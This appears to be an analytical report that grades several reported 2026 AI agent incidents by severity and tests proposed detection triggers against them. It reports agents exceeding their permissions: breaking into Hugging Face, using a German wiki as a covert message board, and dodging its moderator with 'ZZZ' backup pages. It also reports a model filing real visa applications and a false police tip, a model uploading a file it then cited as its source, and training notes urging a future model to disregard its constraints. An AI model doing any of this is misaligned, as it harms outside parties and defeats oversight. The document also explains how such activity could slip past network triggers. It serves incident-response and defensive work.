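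OpenAI now expects its responders to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. It is also developing triggers linked to severity levels, and software that would end a test if nobody answered the alert. The 30-minute rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, since that alert was plainly not false.

### The German wiki

Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents used it as a message board to swap answers and discuss ways round OpenAI's restrictions.

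In Willison's timeline, agents posted their first links on DseWiki on 24 May, and a volunteer moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, then resumed for a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out. In a passage quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the researchers who discovered the edits wrote that OpenAI learned of the activity a day before it collapsed, which would mean about 21 June. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said only that officials had learned of it "weeks ago". Both could be true if the engineers who stopped the agents didn't tell senior staff.

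The grade is S3 from the first signal, because the agents had changed somebody else's website without permission. If OpenAI stopped them on 22 June, the new edits on 1 July should have raised the grade to S4 until the company knew whether some agents had kept running or new ones had found the same site. The new edits were on a different topic, so it seems more likely that new agents made them, in which case the grade would have gone back to S3.

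None of the nine hard triggers clearly covers this case. The agents were allowed to read the web, so a reply from the internet was normal. They didn't need a stolen key, and nobody has reported that they touched a monitor. A new trigger could cover agents with read-only access that change an outside page, but it might not have fired here. The researchers say the agents found a way to write using their read access, so a network gateway might have recorded only ordinary reading.

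A limit on volume would have worked better. The agents averaged about 77 edits an hour in the busiest week. A trigger that fired after 100 requests in a day to a site unrelated to the agents' tasks would have gone off within a couple of hours on 16 June, and blocking the site then would have prevented nearly all of the 13,000 edits. The trigger would probably have missed the slower activity in May.

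OpenAI's decision not to disclose the incident shows what can go wrong when an incident's category determines the response. NDTV reports that the company didn't consider it a security incident and thought it resembled behaviour it had already described. In the statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it followed its usual security procedure for the Hugging Face incident, working with the victim immediately and telling the public the next day, but had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question.

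The distinction is reasonable for choosing which specialists to call, but it left out the people who ran the wiki. Reuters reports that the site's operator spent hours cleaning up, and that Helmut Leitner, who hosts it, said OpenAI had not been in touch. An S3 rating would have required someone to contact them, whatever the incident's category. The same investigation found that agents had used at least ten more sites in this way, and other operators may have been deleting strange messages without knowing whom to call.

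### Visa applications and a false tip

In the visa case, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it instead. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

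The first signal, a broken test page, was an ordinary fault and needed no grade. The incident became an S3 with the first application, because the model had sent something to an outside organisation without permission, and it remained an S3 in the final grading. The lack of damage affects how long the response lasts, but Anthropic still had to tell the department about the false applications in its system.

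Whether a trigger would have fired depends on how Anthropic set up the test. If the environment was supposed to be sealed, the first reply from the State Department's site would have set off the internet trigger before the model submitted anything, and cutting the link would have prevented all 20 applications. If the model was free to browse, no trigger on the list applies. A simpler safeguard would have been to let the model reach only the practice site. Even without any safeguard, anyone who noticed the May applications could have prevented the ones in August.

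The false homicide tip is also an S3 throughout. When Anthropic found it in late September, nobody there could have known whether detectives had acted on it. The company later learned that police had treated it as spam, but the model had still sent invented evidence to strangers. No hard trigger covers a model that fills in a public form while browsing with permission.

This case mainly shows how to count delay. Poor detection meant that Anthropic took about ten weeks to find the tip, and the police heard about it in early October. Notification came about a week or two after discovery, which is still slow for an S3, where contacting the outside party is part of the first response. A company that published only the time from discovery to notification would look much faster than it was.

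| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days, from the first intrusion to OpenAI's alert | 1 day |
| German wiki | About 4 weeks, if OpenAI found out around 21 June | The host said OpenAI had not been in touch |
| False homicide tip | About 10 weeks | About 1 to 2 weeks |

The Hugging Face figures depend on what counts as discovery. OpenAI told Hugging Face only a day after the 19 July alert, but its staff had known since 27 June that agents were using the package server to reach other machines, and some had seen unauthorised internet access a month before that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

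OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that figure has the same problem. It counts from the breach, so readers can't tell whether the company was slow to detect it or slow to report it. Anyone who publishes a delay should give the dates of both the breach and its detection.

### A file about lakes

The lake file in OpenAI's September reports is the mildest of the five cases. The model had calculated its answer itself, so it had no web page to cite until it uploaded the file to a public site. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reports that models had done this more than once, with the earliest example dating from October 2025.

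The first signal would presumably come from a user who notices that the source is only a few minutes old. At that point the incident looks like a misleading answer, which is an S1. Once someone confirms that the model created the file itself, the strict rule makes it an S3, because the model changed something external without permission. A senior commander then has to respond within 15 minutes, even though the file is only about lakes.

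That is clearly too much. The rule exists because an operator can't see what happens on somebody else's system, but here anyone could read the file and probably get it removed. A sensible exception would be to grade a harmless file S2 if it is on a service meant for public uploads, contains no private data and alters nobody else's work. The company should write the exception down before the next case. If the commander just ignored the rule this time, people would soon ignore it for more serious incidents too.

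Another of the September cases shows the opposite weakness. OpenAI found 27 notes that an unreleased version of Astra had left during training, telling its future self to disregard its normal constraints. One said, "You do not answer to corporations or governments." If the model bypassed no safeguards and affected nobody outside, the ordinary criteria grade this S1, two levels below the lake file. Most people would find the notes more worrying than the lake file, and they would be right. The grade will be higher only if someone uses their judgement to raise it.

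### Where graders would disagree

The OECD's news monitor labelled reports of the Hugging Face breach and other escapes a "hazard", but in September it labelled the altering of pages on a dormant German programming wiki an "incident", meaning that harm had occurred. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) classifies the altered pages as harm to property and communities. Under these labels, defacing a dormant wiki ranks above a break-in at Hugging Face, a large company.

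These automatic labels are weak evidence. The wiki entry even dates the event to 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), a second entry on the same case, dates it to 2024. But human graders could easily disagree too, over whether hours of cleanup count as harm.

Graders also disagree about whether the wiki case was a hacking attempt. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Seetharaman and Satter that it was, because agents had tried to tamper with the site itself, but OpenAI disputed this. The S3 grade doesn't depend on the answer, which is an advantage of grading by effects.

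Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, raises a more basic objection about the Hugging Face incident. She rejects the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argues, as quoted by Common Dreams, that people who use them confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function, in a system doing a task "it was directed and given access to do". On that view, the incident was an engineering failure by OpenAI, which set a hacking test, switched off safeguards and built a sandbox that failed to contain the system.

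Much of this is right. OpenAI did give its models a hacking task with reduced safeguards, and some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. The case also does not meet Gruetzemacher's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

The claim that the agents were doing what OpenAI had directed is weaker. OpenAI had told them to exploit a particular piece of software, and Hugging Face was not part of the task. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models may not have realised they were cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face investigator who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Later evidence suggests that the models did realise. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, and one transcript that OpenAI published includes the words "This is arguably unauthorized."

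Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the break-in "a quintessential warning shot" in Common Dreams, and OpenAI itself described it as a "warning shot" in August. One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning.

A grader can accept Khlaaf's explanation and still assign an S4, because S4 means only that responders can't be sure they have stopped the agents. It doesn't require a theory of the agents' intentions. An organisation that uses "control lost" in its criteria should define it this narrowly so that staff don't delay cancelling keys to argue about the nature of AI.

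### What hindsight hides

The triggers appear to work well in the Hugging Face table, partly because their author knew what had happened. The list borrows from guidance that US agencies published in October 2026, three months after the attack, so we should expect it to fit the year's most famous incident. The triggers failed in the wiki case, which is a slightly better test because few people would think of it when writing a list.

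A trigger's condition can also be met without anyone being able to observe it. The agents reached the internet through the package server, which had permission to go online. At a network gateway, the 8 July request would have looked like an approved server fetching a web page. To fire, the internet trigger would have needed either a record linking the server's request to the agent behind it or a list of the sites the server had reason to visit. The July date in the table shows when the trigger should have fired, but it might well not have.

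False alarms are also missing. METR says the July test launched tens of thousands of agents. If a company runs 20,000 agents and has wrongly recorded 1 per cent of their environments as sealed, the internet trigger will pause 200 agents that are doing nothing wrong. After a week of such pauses, staff may ignore a real alarm. This mistake is easy to imagine, because some of OpenAI's training runs in May had internet access by design.

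A trigger can fire without stopping the incident. OpenAI took the server offline and cancelled the keys on 5 July, but the agents found another way out within days. Nobody can tell from the published record whether a trigger in May would only have delayed the break-in or done more good than the table suggests. It might have done more good because the model behind most of the attack was in training during those weeks, and its agents practised using the message board and the internet.

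OpenAI is fairly open about this problem. It says that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight".

A fairer test would use graders who don't know the outcomes. A company could take several months of old alarms, including many that came to nothing, and end each record at the moment the alarm went off. The graders would then rate each record while software ran the triggers over the same records. The company would count how many real incidents the triggers caught and how many harmless jobs they would have interrupted. It should settle the list of triggers before anyone opens the logs, because otherwise the company will keep adjusting the thresholds until the triggers catch every incident people already know about.
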